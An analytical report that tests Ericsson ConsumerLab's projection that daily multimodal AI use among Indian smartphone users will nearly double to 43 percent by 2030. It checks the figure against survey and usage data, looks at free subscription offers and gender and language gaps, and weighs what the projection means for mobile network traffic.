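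The 2024 forecasts may be too low. In them, the number of weekly generative AI users grows 2.5-fold by 2029. Since that number can't exceed the number of smartphone users, no more than about 40 percent of smartphone users can have been weekly users in mid-2024. In the survey behind the October 2026 report, half were using AI daily, so at least half were using it weekly. If the weekly share in 2024 was 30 percent, the number of users had already grown by two-thirds in one or two years, and if it was 20 percent, the forecast for 2029 had already come true. The comparison is rough because the October figure covers AI of any kind, the 2024 figure covers only generative AI apps, and the two surveys cover different sets of markets. Still, it gives no sign that the 2024 respondents expected too much.

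The comparison isn't possible yet for India, because coverage of the October report includes no weekly figure and the 67 percent applied only to 5G users.

Ericsson's forecasts from network measurements have a better record than ConsumerLab's forecasts from survey respondents' expectations. In November 2019, the Mobility Report forecast 24 gigabytes a month per smartphone and 2.6 billion 5G subscriptions for 2025. Actual use was 22 gigabytes, 8 percent below the forecast, and there were 2.96 billion subscriptions, 14 percent above it. A 14 percent error in the Indian projection would put the outcome at 37 or 49 percent instead of 43. That would be a good result for a survey of this kind, because the Mobility Report has the advantage of forecasting quantities that Ericsson has tracked for many years.

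Ericsson had to lower the traffic forecast several times. It said new devices and services such as augmented reality "did not reach the market or scale as expected", so an overestimate of the same technology affected both publications. IEEE Techblog also reports that Ericsson calls AI-driven traffic "inherently more uncertain" to forecast and prefers several scenarios to a single number. The 43 percent is also a forecast about AI, but Ericsson gives it as a single number, and its Indian and Thai announcements give no range for any 2030 figure.

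Ericsson's most famous number, 50 billion connected devices by 2020, was a vision the company set out in 2010, not a survey result or, strictly speaking, a forecast. Looking back at ten years of the Mobility Report, Ericsson (2021) conceded that the world was "still on our way" to that number.

Ericsson compared its Mobility Report forecasts of November 2015 with the figures for 2021, and it has now done the same for its 2019 forecasts. ConsumerLab's page has an archive of earlier reports but no comparison of the expectations in them with what happened. The most informative check would be to ask the 2024 or 2025 respondents again what they do now. This would show directly how many of those who expected to use AI had started, and how many of the others had too.

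## Whether India leads other countries

India is well above the global average in daily use of multimodal AI, and Ericsson expects it to stay there. Its lead would barely change, from 12 percentage points today to 13 in 2030, but the ratio of India's rate to the global average would fall from 2.2 to about 1.4.

In Deccan Chronicle's *India's Daily Multimodal AI Use To Nearly Double To 43% By 2030* (2026), the Indian news agency Press Trust of India wrote only that India's projected level is higher than the global estimate, which is correct. Another Indian agency, IANS, went further in Prokerala's *India to lead multimodal AI use, daily usage seen doubling* (2026), describing India as "poised to lead the surge" and "outpacing the global average of 30 per cent".

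### Is India "outpacing" the world?

Besides India, Thailand is the only country with a published pair of figures for daily multimodal use, in the press release on newswit.

| | Today | By 2030 | Gain in points | Growth multiple | Yearly growth over four years | Yearly growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 22% | 43% | 21 | 1.95 | 18% | 14% |
| Thailand | 15% | 41% | 26 | 2.73 | 29% | 22% |
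| All 27 markets | 10% | 30% | 20 | 3.00 | 32% | 25% |

The yearly rate is the constant growth that would turn the first figure into the second over $n$ years:

$$\left(\frac{\text{share in 2030}}{\text{share today}}\right)^{1/n} - 1$$

India's compound annual growth rate over four years is $(43/22)^{1/4} - 1$, or about 18 percent. The period is four years if "today" means 2026, and five if ConsumerLab did the survey in the summer of 2025, which seems slightly more likely. Using five years would lower all three rates without changing their order.

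India is "outpacing" the world in its level of daily use, but not in its growth rate. IANS put India's growth at 95.45 percent, less than half the 200 percent that the same calculation gives for the world.

India gains 21 percentage points and the world 20, but rounding alone could explain the difference. Ericsson publishes whole percentages, so India's exact lead could be from 11 to 13 points today and from 12 to 14 in 2030. The ratio of India's share to the world's falls by much more than rounding could explain.

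High relative growth is harder for a country that starts high, since India would have to reach 66 percent to triple its share. Another measure compares the gain with the share of people who aren't daily users yet. The projected net gain equals 27 percent of that group in India (21 out of 78), 22 percent worldwide (20 out of 90) and 31 percent in Thailand (26 out of 85). On this measure India moves a little faster than the world but more slowly than Thailand. This is a defensible reading of "outpacing", but IANS didn't offer it.

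Measured in years, India's lead over the world stays about the same through 2030 if both shares rise in a straight line. If the rise takes four years, the world reaches India's present 22 percent after about 2.4 years and reaches 30 percent in 2030, about 2.5 years after India. If it takes five years, both lags are about three years.

The global average includes India, which makes India's lead look smaller than it is. If ConsumerLab counts every market equally, the effect is small, because the other 26 markets average about 9.5 percent today and 29.5 percent in 2030. The effect is larger if ConsumerLab weights markets by their number of smartphone users. If India accounts for 300 million of the 1.7 billion people whom the sample represents, the other markets would average about 7 percent today and 27 percent in 2030. India's level would then be three times theirs now and 1.6 times theirs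 in 2030. Under either weighting, India's lead grows by about one percentage point by 2030.

### Whether India ranks first

Neither news agency's report ranks India among the 27 markets. Both compare India only with the global figure, and Ericsson does the same for Thailand. The published figures show only that India is above average and ahead of Thailand.

The arithmetic also doesn't show whether India leads. If all markets are weighted equally, the 25 other than India and Thailand average about 9 percent today, but several could be above 22 percent if enough of the others are close to zero. A few such high figures are quite possible, because the list includes three Gulf states, where people tend to adopt new mobile technology early.

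The lack of any report that India ranked first among the 27 markets is weak evidence that it didn't. A first place would have been an obvious headline for Ericsson's Indian office, and the news agencies would almost certainly have used it. But Ericsson may prefer not to rank its customers' countries in public.

The published figures may also be a biased selection, because Ericsson's national offices write their own releases and are more likely to mention results that flatter their countries. Both countries with a published multimodal figure are above average. Coverage in Italy, which is below average on several other measures, gives no multimodal figure. It does report those other low scores, so Ericsson isn't hiding every unflattering result.

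Italy's multimodal figure is probably low too. TeleSemana reports that Ericsson defines AI super users as people who use multimodal tools intensively, so their share should partly reflect multimodal use in general. According to Ripoli, super users make up 5 percent of smartphone users in Italy, half the global share, and could reach 19 percent by 2030. In Thailand, they make up 12 percent today.

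Zawya puts multimodal AI adoption in Saudi Arabia at 19 percent today and 36 percent by 2030. These figures don't belong in the table above because they come from the January 2026 report, which measured "adoption" and did not specify daily use. They are 3 points below India's figure today and 7 points below it in 2030, but the actual gaps in daily use could be very different.

The safer comparison is with the global figures in the same January report, 13 and 29 percent. Saudi Arabia's lead over the world grows from 6 percentage points to 7, while its ratio to the world falls from about 1.5 to 1.2. India follows the same pattern on a larger scale. Thailand's ratio also falls, from 1.5 to 1.4. In ConsumerLab's projections, the rest of the world partly catches up with all three countries in relative terms, as one would expect when a new habit spreads from early countries to late ones.

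India leads Thailand by 7 percentage points today, but Ericsson projects a lead of only 2 points in 2030. If each country had 1,600 respondents, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference would be about 2.7 points today and 3.4 points for 2030, so today's lead is well outside its margin while the 2030 projection is effectively a tie.

India has far more daily users than Thailand. Thailand has about 70 million people, so 15 percent of its smartphone users can't be more than about 10 million, while the estimate for India was 110 to 155 million. Among the 27 markets, only China could realistically have more daily users than India. An operator planning a network, or a company deciding which languages its assistant should support, may care more about the number of users than the percentage.

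### Agentic AI gives a different order

A country's rank in multimodal AI use does little to predict its rank in agentic AI use. Ericsson expects 63 percent of smartphone users in the United Arab Emirates to use agentic AI by 2030, as Telecompaper reported, compared with 52 percent in Thailand and 25 percent in Italy.

India's place in this order is unknown because neither agency gives an Indian figure for agentic AI. India's high multimodal use suggests that its figure would be above average, as Thailand's is, but one other country is weak evidence. People can also speak to an assistant every day without trusting it with a booking or a payment.

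Countries differ mostly in what people expect to do. The Emirates lead Italy by 7 points today (10 percent against 3) and would lead by 38 in 2030, so about four-fifths of the later gap depends on what people say they will do. In multimodal use, by contrast, India already leads the world by 12 points, and its lead in 2030 would be 13. India's lead is therefore more solid than the Emirates' lead over Italy, provided that people in different countries answer questions about their present habits in the same way.

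### Differences in how people answer

People in some countries agree with statements more readily than people in others, or choose the ends of a scale more often. Anne-Wil Harzing compared these habits across 26 countries in *Response Styles in Cross-National Survey Research* (2006) and found major differences, which were related to national traits such as how far people accept hierarchy. People also gave more extreme answers in their own language and chose the middle of the scale more often in English. This complicates surveys in India, where a research company can reasonably use English, Hindi or several other languages, and each choice also changes who can take part.

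Small differences in how people answer surveys can change how countries rank. Suppose that in two countries 36 percent of smartphone users really expect to use multimodal AI daily by 2030. Of the remaining users, 10 percent in the first country and 2 percent in the second tick "yes" anyway because it seems the agreeable or modern answer. The survey would show about 42 percent in the first country and 37 percent in the second, a 5-point gap caused entirely by answering style.

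The same arithmetic gives the amount of overclaiming needed to explain India's lead over the world. If only 10 percent of Indian smartphone users really used multimodal AI daily, about one in eight of the others would have to claim a daily habit they don't have, on top of any overclaiming in the rest of the world. Some respondents surely exaggerate, since people who fill in online surveys for a reward may guess that the researchers want users. But one in eight is a lot for a question about what someone does every day. Answering style could plausibly account for a few points of the lead, but is unlikely to account for all 12.

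For 2030 the risk is greater, as nobody can check an expectation against their own memory.

Ericsson's results for Thailand and Italy allow a rough test of this. If Thais simply said yes more often than Italians, they should score higher on every question, including questions about worries.

| | Thailand | Italy | All 27 markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of agentic AI by 2030 | 52% | 25% | 38% |
| Any daily AI use by 2030 | 67% | 56% | about two in three |
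| Expect to use AI on another type of device | 30% | 27% | about 30% |
| Daily AI users worried about fake or compromised assistants | 34% | 45% | more than half |

Thais are far ahead of Italians on agentic AI, level or nearly level with them on devices, and well below them on worry. A general habit of agreeing can't produce that pattern, so at least part of the gap on agentic AI probably reflects what people in the two countries really think. The comparison is limited because the questions may have had different formats, and because someone who is keen on AI has a reason to worry less about it. It also isn't direct evidence about India, for which the agencies give none of these figures.

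### Samples that fit some countries better than others

Even if people in every country answered surveys in the same way, online respondents would resemble the population more closely in some countries than in others. In the Emirates, almost everyone is online and most people live in cities, so respondents can be fairly typical. ConsumerLab's last fully described sample in India was urban, so its respondents can't be typical of the whole country.

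The Saudi sample is skewed in a different way. According to Zawya, about 1,300 of its roughly 1,500 respondents (about 87 percent) were active 5G users. In the Indian survey a year earlier, the share was 60 percent. Part of this difference reflects actual adoption, since 5G arrived earlier in Saudi Arabia. But a ranking of the two countries would partly compare people with newer phones to people with older ones, and it would be hard to tell how much this contributed to any gap.

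Survey coverage matters most for the comparison with Thailand. The earlier estimate of about 16 percent for India, which allows for lower use outside the surveyed cities, would put India 1 point ahead of Thailand today instead of 7. Thailand's figure may also need correcting, but probably by less, because an online survey can reach a larger share of its population.

India would still be above the global average after this correction. The average would also fall, because it includes India and other large countries with people the survey misses. It is therefore fairly safe to say that India's smartphone users are well above average today, but less safe to say that they are ahead of Thailand's. Ranking India first would require the figures for the other 25 markets.

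## What other measurements show about AI use in India

No organisation other than Ericsson appears to have published a figure for daily multimodal AI use in India, so its 22 percent figure cannot be checked directly. Surveys, AI companies' usage records and per-capita estimates can still narrow down what the figure plausibly means, as long as one keeps track of what each measures.

### Surveys of internet users

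The highest recent figure is 44 percent, the share of India's 958 million active internet users who used AI features such as voice search, image search, chatbots and AI filters in 2025, according to Sangani (2026), in *India's internet user base tops 950 million*. That share, about 420 million people, comes from a survey by the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, and the research company Kantar. By age, 57 percent of users aged 15 to 24 and 52 percent of those aged 25 to 44 had used AI in the past year, according to IndianStartupNews.

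IAMAI's measure covers similar activities to Ericsson's. Voice search and image search both fit Ericsson's description of multimodal AI, and a filter that redraws a face in a video arguably does too. The big difference is frequency, because IAMAI counts people who searched by voice even once in a year, while Ericsson counts daily users. The earlier estimate put Ericsson's 22 percent at 155 million people at most, a little over a third of IAMAI's 420 million. That proportion is believable, since people who search by voice at all often do it out of habit.

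A year earlier, the same survey found that nine in ten Indian internet users had used apps with embedded AI, according to Entrepreneur India's *Internet Users in India Set to Cross 900 Mn* (2025). The later, lower figure is very unlikely to mean that AI use in India halved in 2025, because almost any app can have embedded AI. A shopping app, for example, may use AI to choose which products to show first without its users knowing. The definition alone can therefore change the result by more than 40 percentage points, about twice the rise that Ericsson projects by 2030.

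IAMAI's figures also help estimate AI use in the villages and small towns that ConsumerLab's 2024 survey left out. IndianStartupNews reports that 230 million urban users make up 56 percent of the urban total, which implies about 410 million urban internet users and 550 million rural ones. It also reports that 588 million Indians watched short videos in 2025, with rural viewers slightly outnumbering urban ones. That means about 70 percent of urban users and about 55 percent of rural users watched them, so a rural user was roughly three-quarters as likely to watch. If the same ratio held for multimodal AI, a 22 percent rate in the surveyed cities would mean about 19 percent nationally, instead of the 16 percent that follows from assuming everyone else is half as likely to use it. Watching short videos takes less effort than using an AI assistant, so 19 percent is probably near the optimistic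 end.

The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford University, surveys online news users in many countries about chatbots. The institute's *Alarm bells are ringing in my brain* reports that 22 percent of Indian respondents to the 2026 survey used chatbots for news, compared with 10 percent globally. Ericsson's baselines happen to be the same two numbers, but the questions have little in common, since someone can get news from a chatbot by typing, and many people who talk to an assistant never ask it for news.

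The institute warns that its Indian respondents are mainly English-speaking users of online news and don't represent the country. In both online surveys, Indian respondents were at about twice the global level, which could reflect a real difference or unrepresentative samples. Usage records can help show which, because they don't depend on who agrees to fill in a survey.

### Large totals and low use per head

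ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India in February 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports more than 800 million users worldwide, so roughly one in eight was in India. That makes India one of ChatGPT's largest markets, but India has more than one in six of the world's people, so Indians are less likely than the average person to use ChatGPT. The gap is wider if China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, is excluded.

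The contrast is sharper for Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic. In a sample of about a million conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025, India accounted for 5.8 percent of use, second only to the United States. Per person of working age, it came 101st out of 116 countries, as Anthropic reports. Anthropic measures this with an index:

$$\text{usage index} = \frac{\text{country's share of all Claude use}}{\text{country's share of the working-age population}}$$

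In September 2025, Anthropic put India's use of Claude relative to its working-age population at 0.27 and Singapore's at 4.6, where 1 is the level that would be expected from a country's population. The average Singaporean of working age therefore used Claude about 17 times as much as the average Indian. But India has about 250 times as many people of that age, so its total use was about 15 times Singapore's.

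Income explains much of the gap. Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per person tends to have 0.7 percent higher Claude use per head. By that rule, a country with ten times India's GDP per person would use Claude about five times as much per head ($10^{0.7} \approx 5$). Anthropic also found that India's use per head is about what its income predicts, so its low rank isn't evidence that Indians are unusually reluctant to use AI.

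AI use also varies widely within India. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi have about a fifth of the population but account for 52 percent of Indian Claude use. Delhi alone accounts for 10.5 percent, about seven times its share of the population. Software tasks make up 45.2 percent of the tasks that Indians bring to Claude, the highest share of any country. Anthropic counts conversations rather than people, and one programmer may have dozens of conversations a day, so its figures reflect India's IT industry more than the number of Indians who use AI.

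Microsoft estimates that 17.6 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in India used a generative AI product, from any company, in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 17.8 percent worldwide (*Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026). India ranked 63rd of 147 economies, behind the United Arab Emirates (70.1 percent) and the United States (31.3 percent) but ahead of China, Indonesia and all its neighbours in South Asia.

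By Microsoft's count, the share of people in India who use AI is about average. Counting only internet users would hardly change this, since roughly two-thirds of people are online both in India and worldwide. A lead of more than two to one in multimodal use is still possible, but it would have to come from how Indians use AI rather than how many use it.

Microsoft's method has weaknesses that matter a lot in India. According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the company starts with anonymous data collected by its own software, then adjusts for access to devices and for use on phones. Microsoft's software runs mostly on computers, while most Indians go online only by phone, so the Indian figure depends heavily on the phone adjustment. The measure also covers only selected AI websites and apps and leaves out AI features inside other software (Our World in Data,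 *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools*, 2026). It may therefore miss Indians who use AI only through a messaging app or a phone's search bar.

### Is 22 percent plausible?

The table gives the percentages as numbers of people, which makes the measures easier to compare. Its figures are based on an assumed population of about a billion Indians aged 15 to 64 and, for Ericsson's 22 percent, on the earlier estimate of 110 to 155 million people.

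| Source | What counts | How recently | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sangani, on IAMAI's survey | Voice search, image search, chatbots, filters | Past year | 420 million |
| Microsoft | Selected generative AI sites and apps | Past quarter | 175 million |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Past week | More than 100 million |
| Ericsson | Multimodal AI | Every day | 110 to 155 million |

Anyone who uses AI daily has also used it in the past quarter. If Ericsson and Microsoft counted the same products, between 63 and 89 percent of Indians who used generative AI in early 2026 would have used it with voice, pictures or video every day. That share is far too high, because in Thailand fewer than three in ten daily AI users are daily multimodal users, and many people who used AI during a quarter will have tried it only a few times.

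Comparing Thailand with Italy also helps explain the mismatch. In Ericsson's survey, 52 percent of Thai smartphone users use AI every day, while Microsoft estimates that only 12.4 percent of Thais aged 15 to 64 use generative AI at all during a quarter. In Italy the two figures are much closer, at 38 percent and 30.2 percent. Thais depend on their phones for internet access much more than Italians do, so one would expect a larger gap in Thailand if Microsoft misses a lot of AI use on phones. Survey respondents who are unusually keen on AI could also produce the gap, but most Thais are online, so an online sample there should not be several times as keen as the population.

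The gap in India probably arises partly because Microsoft doesn't capture some AI use, such as spoken searches and assistants inside other apps, and partly because ConsumerLab's respondents are urban and well connected. The 22 percent is plausible if ConsumerLab counted everyday voice and image search on a phone, which would be easily compatible with IAMAI's figures. It looks much too high as the share of smartphone users who talk or send pictures to a chatbot like ChatGPT every day.

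### Voice and images

The most direct evidence on voice use in India conflicts with Ericsson's. OpenAI compared use of ChatGPT's tools across countries and found India above the global median for every tool it measured except Voice Mode, which lets people talk with the chatbot aloud. Subscribers to the more expensive plans in India used data analysis at about four times the median rate and Codex, a programming tool, at about three times.

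This doesn't contradict Ericsson outright. Voice Mode is only one way to speak to an AI service, and people can dictate a question or photograph a page of homework without it. Also, the comparison is with the median country, while Ericsson's 10 percent is an average. Even so, if Indians talked to AI assistants more than twice as much as other people, it would be odd for Voice Mode to be the one tool where they didn't stand out.

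Part of the reason may be who uses ChatGPT in India. Users aged 18 to 24 send just under half of all messages, compared with about a third worldwide, and those aged 18 to 34 send about 80 percent. Questions about programming are nearly three times the global median, and questions about education nearly twice. Students and programmers type easily, often in English, and much of what they want from a chatbot is text or code they can copy, so they have less need for voice.

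Indians seem to search by voice and camera more than people elsewhere. Google has said for several years that India has more users of voice and image search than any other country. In the early 2020s, it also said the share of Indians who searched by voice every day was nearly twice the global average, which is close to the ratio of 2.2 between Ericsson's Indian and global baselines. Google has since added generative AI to its search engine, so people who kept searching this way now use multimodal AI without having changed their habits, and may or may not have reported it in ConsumerLab's survey.

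Microsoft also lists better support for local languages and for multimodal use as a likely driver of the recent surge in AI use in Asia. Its evidence is almost entirely about language. AI models have improved on a test of knowledge in 14 languages, including Hindi and Bengali, and use in South Korea jumped after OpenAI released a model that was much better at Korean. Microsoft gives no figures for how many people use voice or images, so the multimodal part of its explanation is a reasonable guess.

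Use of some Indian services would be hard to count in any of these sources. Bhashini, a government programme, provides translation and speech recognition in Indian languages for other organisations to build into their own services. Sarvam, a company in Bangalore, sells speech models to businesses for the same purpose. A farmer who asks a spoken question through a government app that uses Bhashini is using multimodal AI, but probably wouldn't call it that in a survey. If the same farmer calls an automated voice service from a basic keypad phone, the call falls outside Ericsson's measure.

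### Free subscriptions

Three giveaways made advanced AI services free for many Indians in the second half of 2025. In July, the telecom operator Airtel began offering its customers a year of Perplexity Pro, a subscription to an AI search service. At the end of October, its rival Jio began offering customers on unlimited 5G plans 18 months of Google's AI Pro plan, which includes Gemini. OpenAI made its cheapest subscription, ChatGPT Go, free for a year from 4 November.

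How the offers affect the 22 percent baseline depends on when ConsumerLab did its survey, which is uncertain. If it was in the summer of 2025, the survey came before the offers from Jio and OpenAI, and most of Airtel's customers had had little time to try Perplexity. Any increase the offers caused would then come on top of the 22 percent. If it was in the spring of 2026, all three offers were running, and some of the daily use recorded in the survey may have depended on them.

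Microsoft's figures allow a rough check of whether the free offers from Jio and OpenAI increased AI use. The Indian share rose from 14.2 percent in the first half of 2025 to 15.7 percent in the second half and 17.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Measured between the midpoints of these periods, growth rose from 0.25 to 0.42 percentage points a month, a factor of about 1.7, just as the offers began. But worldwide growth rose by about the same factor, from 0.20 to 0.33 points a month, which suggests that the offers brought in few people who weren't already using AI.

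That makes sense, because basic versions of ChatGPT and Gemini were already free. A subscription mainly gives existing users higher limits on messages, image creation and uploads. It could well have led some people who mostly typed to send photographs too, but this would not change Microsoft's count of users.

According to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026), the first free years of ChatGPT Go ran out on 4 November 2026, after which the plan costs 399 rupees a month. That is more than the average Indian mobile customer pays for phone service. The subscription renews unless the customer cancels, and on 1 December Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) explained how to stop the charge. Because customers signed up at different times, their free years will keep ending for months. The first Jio customers to get Google's free plan keep it until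 about the end of April 2027.

OpenAI evidently expects some people to leave over the price. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some subscribers who try to cancel are offered a price of 99 rupees a month for three months. The offer may appear after they give price as the reason and name Gemini as the alternative. *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it would show advertisements to Indian users of the free version and of Go.

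Neither OpenAI nor Airtel has published how many customers stayed once they had to pay. Even a high number would be hard to interpret so soon, since some people forget to cancel. Losing subscribers may not affect Ericsson's measure much, because someone who cancels ChatGPT Go can still use the free version, and one spoken question or photograph a day is usually within its limits. Heavier uses, such as creating many images or holding long conversations over live video, are more likely to drop. The end of the free offers could therefore reduce total multimodal use considerably while hardly changing the share of people who use it daily.

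OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's weekly users have grown fastest, in percentage terms, in countries that score lower on the United Nations' human development measure, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In the same passage, OpenAI mentions ChatGPT's free version and Go, a low-cost subscription. This doesn't show that price caused the growth, because fast percentage growth is also easier when there are few users to begin with.

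### Language, phones and gender

Roughly one in five Indians aged seven or over can't read and write, and many others type with difficulty. They have the most to gain from speaking to an AI service, but they are among the least likely to be in an online survey, so ConsumerLab's respondents may tell us little about how quickly these people will start using one.

How well voice works for them depends on speech recognition. The usual measure is the word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with what the person actually said:

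$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the software replaced with a wrong one, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words spoken. If errors are independent, a ten-word question has about a 35 percent chance of being transcribed without a mistake at an error rate of 10 percent, and about a 6 percent chance at 25 percent. An AI model can often infer what the person meant despite a wrong word, but this is harder when the software gets the name of a crop, a medicine or a village wrong.

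Speech recognition is usually much better in Hindi than in Maithili or Santali because there is far more recorded Hindi speech for training. Accents, background noise and the common habit of mixing in English words cause further errors. India's constitution recognises 22 languages, but Microsoft's evidence on language quality covers only two of them, in written form. A better model can still increase use, as in South Korea, where the share of AI users rose by 43 percent between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, compared with 24 percent in India. No single model could have the same effect in India, because an improvement in Tamil does not help someone who speaks only Marathi.

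People can use multimodal AI on a cheap phone with a microphone, a camera and a decent connection, because AI services do most of their computing in data centres. Price is a bigger obstacle for people who don't have a smartphone yet, and a shortage of memory chips raised the price of cheap phones in 2026. Price also matters for features that run on the phone itself, which need more memory than the cheapest phones have.

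The gap in phone ownership between men and women is a bigger obstacle to daily use. India's official telecoms survey of early 2025 found a smartphone in about 85 percent of households, but only about half of rural women had their own mobile phone of any kind, compared with about four in five rural men. A woman who borrows her husband's phone can use AI occasionally, but she is less likely to use it daily or to ask about her health or money.

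ChatGPT's records show a similar gender gap. OpenAI doesn't collect users' gender, so it infers gender from first names. In India, a little under 60 percent of users have typically masculine names and a little over 40 percent have typically feminine ones. Worldwide, users with feminine names send slightly more than half of all messages. If India's split is 58 to 42, about 58 million of its 100 million weekly users are men and 42 million are women. About 16 million more women would have to use ChatGPT to equal the number of men.

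The true gender gap could be a bit smaller, because a woman who uses a male relative's account counts as a man. OpenAI says the gap has narrowed over the past year. But ConsumerLab would easily miss what remains. If its sample has equal numbers of men and women, as survey samples often do, it gives women as much weight as men even though fewer women have smartphones. The women it reaches online are also likely to be those with their own phones.

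### Is 43 percent too low or too high?

The share of smartphone users in India who use multimodal AI daily has to grow by 14 to 18 percent a year to rise from 22 to 43 percent by 2030, depending on when the survey took place. Other measures of AI use in India have grown faster recently.

Microsoft's figures show that the share of Indians using generative AI grew by 24 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are ten and a half months apart, so this is about 28 percent a year. That may be a slight underestimate, because people had six months in which to be counted in the earlier figure and only three in the later one. Among the Reuters Institute's Indian respondents, the share using chatbots for news rose from 18 percent in 2025 to 22 percent in 2026, a relative increase of 22 percent. The 2025 figure is reported in ThePrint's *Indians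 biggest consumers of AI-generated news & most comfortable with it*. With about 2,000 people in each survey, the margin of error on the 4-point rise would be about 2.5 points, so the growth is probably real but its rate is uncertain.

Percentage growth normally slows as a habit spreads, so neither rate will continue unchanged until 2030. Microsoft's figures allow both a cautious and an optimistic projection for 2030, because five more periods of ten and a half months end almost exactly in the middle of that year.

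| If India's growth since early 2025 continues | Share of Indians aged 15 to 64 using generative AI in mid-2030 |
|---|---|
| By the same number of points each period (3.4) | 35% |
| By the same percentage each period (24%) | 51% |

If smartphone use spreads as expected, Ericsson's 43 percent of smartphone users would be about a third of Indian adults under 70. In the first row, almost every Indian who uses generative AI would have to use it daily with voice, images or video. In the second, about two-thirds would. Both shares are hard to believe, but so is the corresponding share today, which is already between 63 and 89 percent. The mismatch comes from the different starting levels of the two measures and is little indication of whether Ericsson's growth rate is too high.

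Global AI use has kept growing since then, reaching 18.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, one percentage point more than in the first, according to Microsoft figures reported in RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026). Before that, use had been growing somewhat faster in India than in the world as a whole.

The concentration of AI use among young people is the best reason to doubt that growth will stay fast. Suppose that half of India's smartphone users are under 35 and that they make up 80 percent of daily multimodal AI users, the same as their share of ChatGPT messages. If 22 percent of all smartphone users used multimodal AI daily, that would include about 35 percent of the younger half and 9 percent of the older half. At 43 percent overall, the shares would be 69 and 17 percent. Getting more than two-thirds of young people to use any AI every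 day is hard, so much of the growth would have to come from people over 35. Message share is a poor measure of user share, since young people probably send more messages each, which would make the real split less extreme.

For the smartphone users that ConsumerLab reaches, a doubling by 2030 looks, if anything, a little low. AI use in India has recently grown faster than that, and phone makers and app companies keep adding voice and camera features to products that hundreds of millions of Indians already use. But nobody can judge whether the 43 percent figure itself is too high or too low without knowing which uses ConsumerLab counted to get 22 percent. A looser or stricter definition could change the figure more than four years of growth would.

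## What Ericsson concludes for mobile networks

Ericsson concludes from its survey that operators will have to upgrade their networks for AI. It expects people to send AI services more pictures, video and speech, so phones will upload more data, much of it in short bursts in crowded places. It also finds that the heaviest AI users care more than others about quick responses. It advises operators to add uplink capacity, move to newer versions of 5G and use network slicing, which divides one 5G network into virtual parts so that some traffic can have assured performance. Ericsson's Thai release on newswit sets out this argument most fully. The Indian version in Business Standard follows the same outline and describes traffic becoming "more upload-heavy and unevenly distributed".

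Ericsson sells the equipment and software for nearly all of this, in a shrinking market. Worldwide sales of radio network equipment fell from $45 billion in 2022 to $35 billion in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by IEEE Techblog. In those three years Ericsson's own revenue shrank by about 13 percent, to $23.1 billion. Because Ericsson has a commercial interest in the argument, it should be checked against traffic data as well as survey answers.

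### How much data multimodal AI sends

A high-definition video call sends about 1 to 3 megabits per second from a smartphone, according to Ericsson's *The rise of uplink demand in AI-driven mobile networks* (2026), an article from its June 2026 Mobility Report. If someone shows an AI assistant live video at the lower rate for ten minutes a day, the phone sends

$$\frac{1\ \text{megabit/s} \times 600\ \text{s} \times 30\ \text{days}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}} = 2{,}250\ \text{megabytes a month}$$

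or a little over 2 gigabytes. At the higher rate it is nearly 7. The average smartphone in Ericsson's India region, which includes Nepal and Bhutan, used 37 gigabytes a month at the end of 2025, so this one habit would add between 6 and 18 percent.

Speech and photographs are far smaller. The table assumes 32 kilobits per second for compressed speech and 3 megabytes for a photograph.

| Daily habit | Upload per month | Compared with 37 gigabytes |
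|---|---|---|
| One ten-second spoken question | 1.2 megabytes | 0.003% |
| One photograph | 90 megabytes | 0.2% |
| Ten minutes of spoken conversation | 72 megabytes | 0.2% |
| Ten minutes of live video | 2,250 to 6,750 megabytes | 6% to 18% |

All four people in the table count equally as daily multimodal users, so the share in India could rise from 22 to 43 percent with almost no effect on the country's networks if the new users mostly ask spoken questions. The projection supports Ericsson's argument only to the extent that people use live video, and neither Business Standard nor IANS gives a figure for live video use.

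The effect on uploads alone is larger. Downloads make up about 90 percent of ordinary mobile traffic, so if India is typical, the average phone there uploads about 3.7 gigabytes a month. Ten minutes of live video a day would raise that by 60 to 180 percent.

If all of the 43 percent used live video in this way, the average Indian smartphone, counting those whose owners never use AI, would send an extra 1 to 3 gigabytes a month. Ericsson forecasts average use of 70 gigabytes a month in 2031, so even this extreme case would add only 1 to 4 percent to total traffic. Uploads would grow by 14 to 41 percent if they still make up a tenth of the total.

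The real load could be lower. An assistant doesn't need smooth video to recognise a leaking pipe, and one compressed picture a second may be enough. Many people will also use live video at home on Wi-Fi, which doesn't use the mobile network unless the home's broadband runs over 5G.

### Measured AI traffic

Generative AI's share of mobile data on one operator's network rose from 0.06 percent to 0.31 percent in 18 months, according to Ericsson's November 2026 Mobility Report. *Raport Ericsson Mobility* (2026), Ericsson's Polish press release on infoWire.pl, gives both figures. IEEE Techblog reports that Ericsson counted traffic from 29 AI apps during one week in late September and early October 2026. ChatGPT accounted for about 70 percent of that traffic.

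AI traffic contains a larger share of uploads than other traffic does, about 30 percent compared with 10. Together these figures give AI's share of all uploads on that network:

$$\frac{0.31\% \times 0.30}{0.10} \approx 0.9\%$$

In 2025 uploads were 25 percent of AI traffic, and the same calculation with the earlier share of 0.06 percent puts AI at 0.15 percent of uploads. AI's share of uploads has grown about sixfold but is still below 1 percent. This growth supports Ericsson's conclusion, but the traffic is too small to justify rebuilding a network.

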